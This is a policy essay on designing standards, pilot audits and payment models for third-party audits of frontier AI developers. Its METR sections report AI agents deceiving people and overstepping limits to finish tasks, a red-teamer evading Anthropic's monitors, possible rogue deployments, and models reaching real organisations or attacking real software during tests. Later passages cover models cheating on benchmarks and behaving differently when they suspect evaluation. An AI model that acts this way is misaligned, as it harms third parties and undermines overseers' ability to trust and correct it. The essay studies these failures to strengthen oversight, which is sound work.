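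The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's drafting work against any harm to competition. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting can also limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages. The act protects only bodies whose procedures provide openness, balance, due process, an appeal and consensus, which is another reason to follow the steps above. It does not protect participating companies, so developers will probably want a competition lawyer present as much as the nonprofit does.

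### Speed and consensus

A small group of experts can publish fastest. The Frontier Model Forum announced a series of technical reports in April 2025 and had published the one on third-party assessments by August. It could move quickly because the report describes practices among its own member firms, so it didn't have to persuade any opponents. AEF-1 came from a similarly narrow group of third-party evaluators. Both documents are useful first drafts, but neither group had to accept a rule that hurt its own members.

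A formal consensus body takes years to write standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The committee writes harmonised standards, which turn the AI Act's legal requirements into technical specifications that companies can follow to show they comply. Adam Leon Smith noted in his newsletter that the standards were due by August 2025 but had slipped to 2026.

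One of them, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that companies need for high-risk AI. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, a catalogue entry, dates the start of its public enquiry to October 30, 2025. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12, 2026, and it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard took about eight months to go from public draft to adoption, but the committee was more than four years old when the draft came out. A law can take effect before the related standards are ready, but in this case the law's timetable moved too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028.

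A committee that skips a step to save time can lose the chance to fix flaws before publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets a standard skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well. The committee then leaves any comments for the next version, so a standard may be published with a serious flaw that someone has already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a formal approval vote on EN 18286 that closed on June 11, 2026, so that standard apparently did not skip its final vote.

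Outsiders have also questioned how open the European process is. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had asked the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21. In November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even when a formal body follows proper procedures, people can be unsure who influenced the text.

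The international process is no faster. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, created a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Their standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. In a keynote at ANSI's 2026 innovation summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents. METR was already testing attacks on Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents in March of that year.

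NIST is trying to shorten the formal route by doing the early work itself. In March 2025 it announced "zero drafts", detailed proposals that a formal body can start from. NIST collects suggestions for topics, releases a concept paper, and revises its draft through several rounds of public comment. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, says that NIST took up documentation and testing, two of the four topics it first offered.

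NIST released the documentation draft in July 2026, 16 months after announcing the project, and took comments until September 16. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes templates that would let people compare models and datasets. Auditors could use the completed templates, but the testing draft matters more for their work, and it was still an outline at the end of July.

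Under NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the testing standard, the finished draft goes to a US committee, INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42. NIST would then have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor. This stage is slower than NIST's drafting. ISO projects usually take 18 to 36 months, so even if NIST submitted the draft at the start of 2027, the standard would probably appear between mid-2028 and early 2030. NIST plans to define terms and help organisations match tests to their objectives, but considers testing methods too unsettled to prescribe. The standard could help an auditor choose a kind of test for the biological weapon claim, but it would not establish what result counts as dangerous.

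### The government institutes' guide

Government AI institutes have given more practical advice by covering much less. Ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network in November 2024. Twenty months later, around a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guide for third-party evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

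The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide, *Best Practice*, covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that an existing test measures it, that the test is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

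Some of the advice would settle arguments between evaluators. For instance, graders should apply the same criteria to every model, but evaluators may vary the prompts to find the best each model can do. They should record every change to the prompts and its effect on the results. They should also compare automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample, because people who automate grading are tempted to measure whatever a computer can easily score.

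The network left out how to build new tests and how to interpret results. It also left out attacks on safeguards, AI agents, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what a person can do. An auditor checking the weapon claim needs most of these. Some of the gaps may close soon. The network plans to work on agents next, and NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment on November 24.

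A nonprofit can use several of these routes at once. Rules on conflicts of interest, publication and redaction change slowly and affect everybody, so they are worth taking to a formal body. Test methods change within months, so a small group should publish them as guidance and keep revising them. The nonprofit could publish a first standard within a year through a small but balanced committee, then offer the stable parts to a formal body after some pilots. It would then lose control of the text, as NIST will, and should accept this before it starts.

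### Accounting's shielded standard-setter

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a small, private nonprofit group of experts that has written the rules for US company accounts since 1973. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, has the legal power to set those rules, but it recognises FASB's as authoritative and can step in if it disagrees.

FASB used to rely partly on donations from accounting firms and companies, many of which were affected by its rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB, replaced the donations with a compulsory annual fee on listed companies, based on their market value, so a company cannot pay less because it dislikes a rule. The SEC reviews the budget each year. FASB's seven members work full-time, serve five-year terms that their trustees can renew once, and must cut ties with their previous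 employers. They publish drafts, take comments, explain their decisions and pass rules by majority vote.

These protections do not stop companies from going to Congress. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Companies lobbied hard, the Senate condemned the plan by 88 votes to 9, and FASB settled for letting companies disclose the cost in a note. FASB tried again in 2004, after it had started receiving the compulsory fee. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to weaken the rule, but the Senate did not act and FASB kept it. The fee may have helped, but Enron and other accounting scandals had also made it much harder to defend accounts that made companies look better than they were.

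A nonprofit cannot impose a fee on developers, so it can copy only part of this design. Seven full-time members would cost about $3.2 million a year at AVERI's lower rate per staff-year. A cheaper version would have a full-time chair with no ties to a developer, a ban on the chair joining one for a year or two after leaving, and several years of funding agreed before drafting begins. Congress could add the fee if it later wants a standard-setter for AI audits.

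### Whose harms the standard covers

Even a well-shielded board can choose the wrong subject. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, set out eight factors for effective third-party assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

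This worry applies to frontier AI auditing. Evaluators and developers concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. A developer could do well on all three while its chatbot gives bad medical advice or an employer uses its model to reject qualified applicants. It could still advertise that it had passed an independent audit, and patients and job applicants would not know that the auditor never checked for the harms most likely to affect them.

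The usual reply is that a narrow first standard is easier to apply, and this argument has considerable merit. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that there is little agreement about the key risks and that it is very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. A committee that tried to cover every harm could spend years on definitions. Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey of audit methods for CDT, notes that an assessment against defined standards can be a compelling way to prompt specific action. In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, she argued that vague terms enable "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. A standard that covered only whether a developer had followed its own release gate would at least give a clear answer.

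But a narrow rule can leave out the people it should bind. CDT points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their tools were covered, so nobody could tell whether the rest were exempt or breaking it.

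The nonprofit can therefore limit the first standard to a narrow subject, as long as the developer does not decide whether the standard applies. The committee should list the harms it has left out, require every audit report to repeat the list, and set a date for choosing the next subject. Members who represent the public need real influence over that choice. They will probably also need payment, because a patients' group can rarely spare someone for a year of meetings, while a developer can send a lawyer and two engineers.

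## Testing a draft standard in pilot audits

A balanced committee can still agree on a requirement that no auditor can carry out. Pilot audits expose such requirements while the text is easy to change, so a nonprofit should run several before it finalizes the first version.

| What the pilot should establish | What to record | Result that should change the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the access suffices | Each request for evidence, and whether the answer settled the question | The conclusion depends on something the auditor had to take on trust |
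| Whether two teams reach the same conclusion from the same evidence | Each team's ratings, made separately | The teams read a criterion differently |
| What the audit costs | Hours on both sides, computing and legal fees | Only the largest auditors or developers could afford it |
| Which criteria the auditor cannot apply | Every criterion the auditor skipped or had to interpret | The auditor needs a definition or threshold that nobody has written or will share |

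METR's engagements with developers since 2025 are the nearest thing to pilot audits, although they did not test a draft standard. METR has published enough about them to answer some of the questions in the table.

### Four companies in two months

In February and March 2026, METR piloted a new kind of risk assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* points out that no existing regulation is designed to measure this.

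According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models. METR separately assessed what agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether safeguards would stop them. It judged ability from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and what the companies told it about their use of agents. For evidence of intent, it collected publicly reported incidents, incidents the companies disclosed privately, and cases of cheating in its own tests.

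METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

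The three-week embedded assessment at Anthropic was part of this pilot. The METR employee played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had been able to read the employee's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. It therefore concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. An auditor who had only read Anthropic's description of its monitors would probably have missed both findings.

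METR relied on the companies for some of its evidence, including information about how they monitored their agents. Its confidence in monitoring also depended partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A standard should require training records or staff interviews to support such statements, because a company can be wrong about its own training without lying.

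According to METR's announcement, as copied in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR's account of the claims it dropped suggests that a company can still influence a report without formal power to edit it.

The pilot's most reusable feature is its timing. METR assessed how companies were using their models over a fixed period, rather than waiting for a launch. METR thinks repeating such assessments periodically is much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing each model on its release. An audit at launch would miss whatever an agent did inside the company in the months before.

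### What Anthropic corrected

METR had done a narrower review the year before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level.

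METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work, in which METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model, Claude Opus 4, in training for written reasoning about misbehaviour. Penalising such reasoning can teach a model to conceal it rather than behave better.

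Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An auditor who had accepted the completed checklist would have relied on Anthropic's first answer, so a standard should require auditors to follow up on any answer that their conclusion depends on.

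METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had completed only one interview. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person cannot know much about every item on a list that covers training, testing and monitoring.

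Another weak point was that METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic redacted these estimates from the public report, although they mattered to METR's assessment. METR thought the redaction was appropriate, but it meant readers had to trust METR on figures they could not see.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities. Over revisions of both documents, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine.

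The follow-up, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It raised two major objections: Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits on what the model could do by itself.

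For that second point, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. A standard could easily prevent this problem by requiring developers to report first answers as well as final ones.

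Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published a review of each version of the report and recommended the review of the original. Readers can therefore see which weaknesses Anthropic had found on its own and which it fixed only after METR objected. A nonprofit should also publish both reviews in its pilots, since doing so takes little extra work once the auditor has written them.

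METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. An auditor working before release would not have that reassurance. If the standard will require audits before release, at least some pilots need to take place before release too.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the 2026 review. METR said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Yet the veto still applied in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a later report using only the report itself as evidence. METR had begun that engagement before Anthropic announced wider access, and expects different terms in future. Anthropic made no redactions. But if developers can veto pilots, the published ones may look better than the rest, and a committee that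 learns only from those will write a standard suited to cooperative companies.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the review begins. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had reached the internet during hacking tests, and finding three break-ins at real organisations. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

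### A threshold the reviewers could not see

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI notes in the model card that after release it cannot add safeguards or revoke access, so an error in its safety work would be permanent. Before release, OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a malicious user might, and measured how dangerous it became. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

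The scope was narrow. Among other limits, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing it was wise. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

Some of the recommendations improved the work considerably. OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on it. It also added training data closer to what the test measured, and published more about the attackers it had in mind. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. The difference is small, but it shows that a pilot needs a definition of "adopted" before anyone counts.

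The unresolved disagreement was about OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, the level of danger that the tests were supposed to rule out. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. METR never learned what these were or how OpenAI had chosen them, so even though it could judge the quality of the tests, it could not check whether a given score would have counted as dangerous.

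METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. In discussing these same criteria, METR had compared the final research paper with a confidential draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison. METR did so, disclosed the change and kept its conclusions the same.

A criterion can also work at one company and fail at another. METR had assessed whether GPT-5 and Anthropic's models might sabotage their developers. It left this risk out when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it had found it harder to decide what should count as sabotage and thought a convincing assessment might require much closer work with the developer. A committee that saw only the Anthropic review might have required the criterion of every company.

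### Agreement and cost

No second outside team independently repeated METR's work in any of these engagements. The closest thing to a repeat was Anthropic's internal review of its 2025 report, which examined the same argument. But Anthropic showed METR a draft of that review, so any agreement between the two is weak evidence that independent teams would agree.

A single scoring rule can greatly change an evaluation's result. eWeek (2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure. The estimate rose above 270 hours, beyond the range where METR trusts its test, when it counted the same attempts as successes. If a standard did not specify how to score cheating, two honest teams with identical transcripts could report results that differ by a factor of more than 20.

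The percentage of claims on which two audit teams give the same rating can overstate how well they agree. In its 2025 review, METR rated its agreement with 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreeing fully with 14 and mostly with the other two. If a second team assigned the same two ratings at random in the same proportions, the expected share of matches would be (14/16)² + (2/16)², or about 78%. Two pilot teams that matched on 80% of such claims would therefore do little better than chance. The nonprofit should correct for chance agreement and include in the pilot some claims that it expects to fail.

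Cost is easier to measure, but few organisations publish it. Computing is a growing part of it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with sharply rising computing costs and the pace of development. At AVERI's lower rate, a second team that repeated a fifth of METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic would add about $49,000, plus the time it needed to learn the company's systems. Audits also take up the developer's staff time. In the Opus 4.6 review alone, Anthropic had to answer more than two dozen points from METR.

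### When the model notices the audit

An AI model can behave differently if it detects a test, so an auditor may accurately record behaviour that customers will never see. A company's ledger, by contrast, stays the same when an auditor reads it, although employees may behave better while auditors are in the building.

Models now suspect very often that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The suspicion did not necessarily change what the model did each time. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which counts only cases where signals inside the model link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)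 reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

An auditor could correct for the bias that test awareness introduces if its direction were known. Researchers at Apollo Research tested the direction by editing models' written reasoning. Models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed passages recognising a test, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) presents these results, which suggest that ordinary tests make models look safer than they are. But the edits did not change behaviour every time, and Hobbhahn acknowledged that the team did not fully know why. Removing the passages may leave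 some suspicion in the model's hidden computation.

The bias can also make models look less safe than they are. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes models that may comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. The tester's identity seems to matter less, since the average effect was small in Transluce's August 2026 experiment with apparent AI lab employees.

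A reassuring audit result can be nearly worthless if the model suspects it is being tested. After 300 safe answers, an auditor would normally be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1%. In the worst case, safe answers provide no evidence whenever the model suspects a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, only 12 of the 300 answers count, and the upper limit rises to about 22%. With the narrower 43% figure, 171 answers count and the limit is about 1.7%. An auditor therefore needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and how often that suspicion changes its behaviour.

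Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in replays that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A standard should adopt this rule, because otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result.

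Auditors can partly avoid the problem by examining records of ordinary use. In the four-company pilot, METR put little weight on artificial tests of whether models would misbehave and relied more on actual incidents. This works only if the developer records what its agents do. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Auditors can also run pairs of tests that differ only in how artificial they look, and report the difference in results.

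### Staff who are free to answer

An auditor cannot learn from records and tests what the company left out, so a valid pilot needs conversations with staff. Employees know which results surprised them and which documents nobody follows. They will tell the auditor only if they believe they cannot lose their jobs for it.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the firings on October 2 and cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. A week later OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

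The researchers dispute this, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its escaped agents. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

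OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A developer must be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets, and METR has strict confidentiality rules of its own. But even if OpenAI acted fairly, its remaining employees don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator, so the careful ones will probably tell METR or its successors less.

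The pilot contract should set out which subjects staff may discuss and which evaluators may hear about them. The developer should promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering a question within those limits. If it thinks an employee has said too much, it should first ask the auditor to contain the information. It should also tell the auditor when it disciplines anyone who took part, and let the auditor disclose this publicly. If a developer refuses these terms, the work can still be a useful test of its models, but the nonprofit should not count it as a pilot audit.

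### A pilot protocol

A nonprofit can try this protocol first on a claim about procedure, such as whether a developer applied its release gate, and then on a claim about a model's behaviour. It should run the pilots with at least two developers. Companies that volunteer are likely to be the most cooperative, so the nonprofit should try to recruit one that has worked little with evaluators.

1. **Register the questions.** Before the auditor sees any private evidence, publish the questions, the criteria and the tests, with a date. If a test is too dangerous to publish, deposit it with a third party. The developer should give the auditor its danger thresholds at this stage, and METR suggests sharing any updates before an evaluation uses them. The auditor may add questions later but must label them as additions.
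2. **Settle the terms.** Remove any veto over publication, include the protection for staff, and fix a date for the report. If the developer ends the pilot early, the nonprofit should publish that fact.
3. **Log every request.** Record what the auditor asked for, when the answer came, and the reason for any refusal or delay. Note whether the conclusion depends on the missing material. Even if the details are secret, the public can see how many requests the developer refused and what kind they were. Requests that the auditor withdrew under pressure belong in the log too.
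4. **Have a second team repeat part of the work.** Choose another organisation and give it about a fifth of the criteria, including the most important ones and some picked at random. It should receive the same evidence but not the first team's draft. Both teams submit their ratings before they compare them. For one or two criteria, the second team should also gather its own evidence, because two teams can agree perfectly about a misleading file.
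5. **Report signs of test awareness.** State how often the model suspected a test, how the auditor measured this, and whether behaviour differed in more realistic tests or in records of ordinary use.
6. **Count the cost.** Both sides should record their hours by task, so that the committee can see which criteria are expensive and which of those changed the conclusion.
7. **Publish an account of failures.** List the criteria that the auditor could not apply, the disagreements between teams, the auditor's own mistakes and the problems that the developer fixed during the pilot. Publish the review of the developer's original evidence alongside the review of the revised version.

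The committee then decides whether to keep, rewrite or drop each criterion, and publishes its reasons. It should be suspicious of a pilot with no refused requests and no disagreements, since the questions may have been too easy. If auditors could not apply a criterion because a developer withheld evidence, the committee should keep the criterion and strengthen the access terms. Otherwise developers could remove a requirement from the standard by withholding evidence during the pilot.

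## Deciding who appoints and pays the auditor

Donations can cover a few pilots, but regular audits of every frontier developer need a steady source of money. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This auditee-pays model is the easiest to start, because the company has the money and needs nobody's permission to spend it. AI developers already use it. Anthropic pays Accenture, SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, and the Illinois law leaves developers to hire their own auditors.

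Even when the fee does not depend on the result, as AEF-1 requires, the auditor wants next year's contract. Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year whatever the auditor concludes, and would normally keep the same auditor for another four years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $1.2 million in expected fees, which is more than the audit brought in. The auditor can protect the contract without lying, for example by calling a serious problem minor or by no longer asking for a document after the second refusal. Even if no auditor softens its findings, developers can give most of the work to auditors who were lenient to begin with.

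Evaluators who take no fee still need access to the developer's next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this too can soften their conclusions. Changing how auditors are paid therefore solves only part of the problem if the developer can still choose the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year, who visited three times, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports.

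A plant could reportedly buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants under the ordinary system said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random half stayed under the old system, and the other half got four changes:

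1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

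The colleges' repeat readings showed that auditors under the old system had underreported pollution. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

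The four changes together cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so better recruitment does not explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued at these plants, where 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

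Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because plants had little reason to fix small violations even when auditors reported them honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

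The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results. No group of plants got random assignment without central payment, or repeat checks without either, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which hints that the bonuses mattered, but anything else that changed for those plants then could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and central payment would achieve little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit that adopts only central payment therefore shouldn't expect the same results as Gujarat.

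### What carries over to AI

A second measurement of a chimney's emissions shows whether the first was roughly right, but if two teams disagree about whether a model might sabotage its developer, there is no known answer to check them against. A bonus for agreement would reward auditors for guessing what the other team will write. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A nonprofit could do this by training a hidden fault into a test model, or by planting a contradiction in a set of practice records, and publishing how often each auditor finds these planted problems. This would measure auditors' skill better than their honesty when a client is paying them, since they have no reason to hide faults in a test model.

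Auditors also need much longer to learn how a developer works than to find a factory's outlet pipe. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks to cover a small set of questions. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. For a frontier developer, two or three years seems reasonable, provided the developer cannot dismiss the auditor during that term.

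Gujarat has since shown that assignment by a third party can work at a large scale. In 2015 the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's national environmental audit rules of August 2025 also use random selection. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's if they conflict, and that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. The earlier experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

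### Eight announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to approve PIP's design file and quality system before the company could sell the implants in Europe. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Around 2000, PIP began filling some of the implants, at random, with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone.

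Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV inspected PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, never physically examined an implant and never audited PIP's business records. PIP had kept the industrial silicone out of those records and falsified invoices for medical silicone. By the time French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

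The PIP case is weaker evidence against the auditee-pays model than the Gujarat experiment. PIP also deceived the French public authorities, who did not rely on its fees, and the court rulings depended on what TÜV was obliged to check, not on whether it wanted to keep a client. Still, the law let TÜV decide whether to make unannounced visits or order extra tests. Those checks would have cost money and annoyed a customer that could have hired a different notified body. An auditor's incentives matter more when the standard leaves such decisions to the auditor.

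The courts took more than a decade to work out TÜV's responsibility. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

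French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable in the PIP breast implant case. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and Toulon held it liable again in 2017, in a case with more than 20,000 claimants. An appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in 2021 (Euronews, *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court*, 2021). In 2023, France's highest court confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* stresses that the court quashed all or part of the judgments from three appeal courts. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two 2024 rulings under which a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced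 inspections or followed up on suspicious facts, and could have found the defect by doing so.

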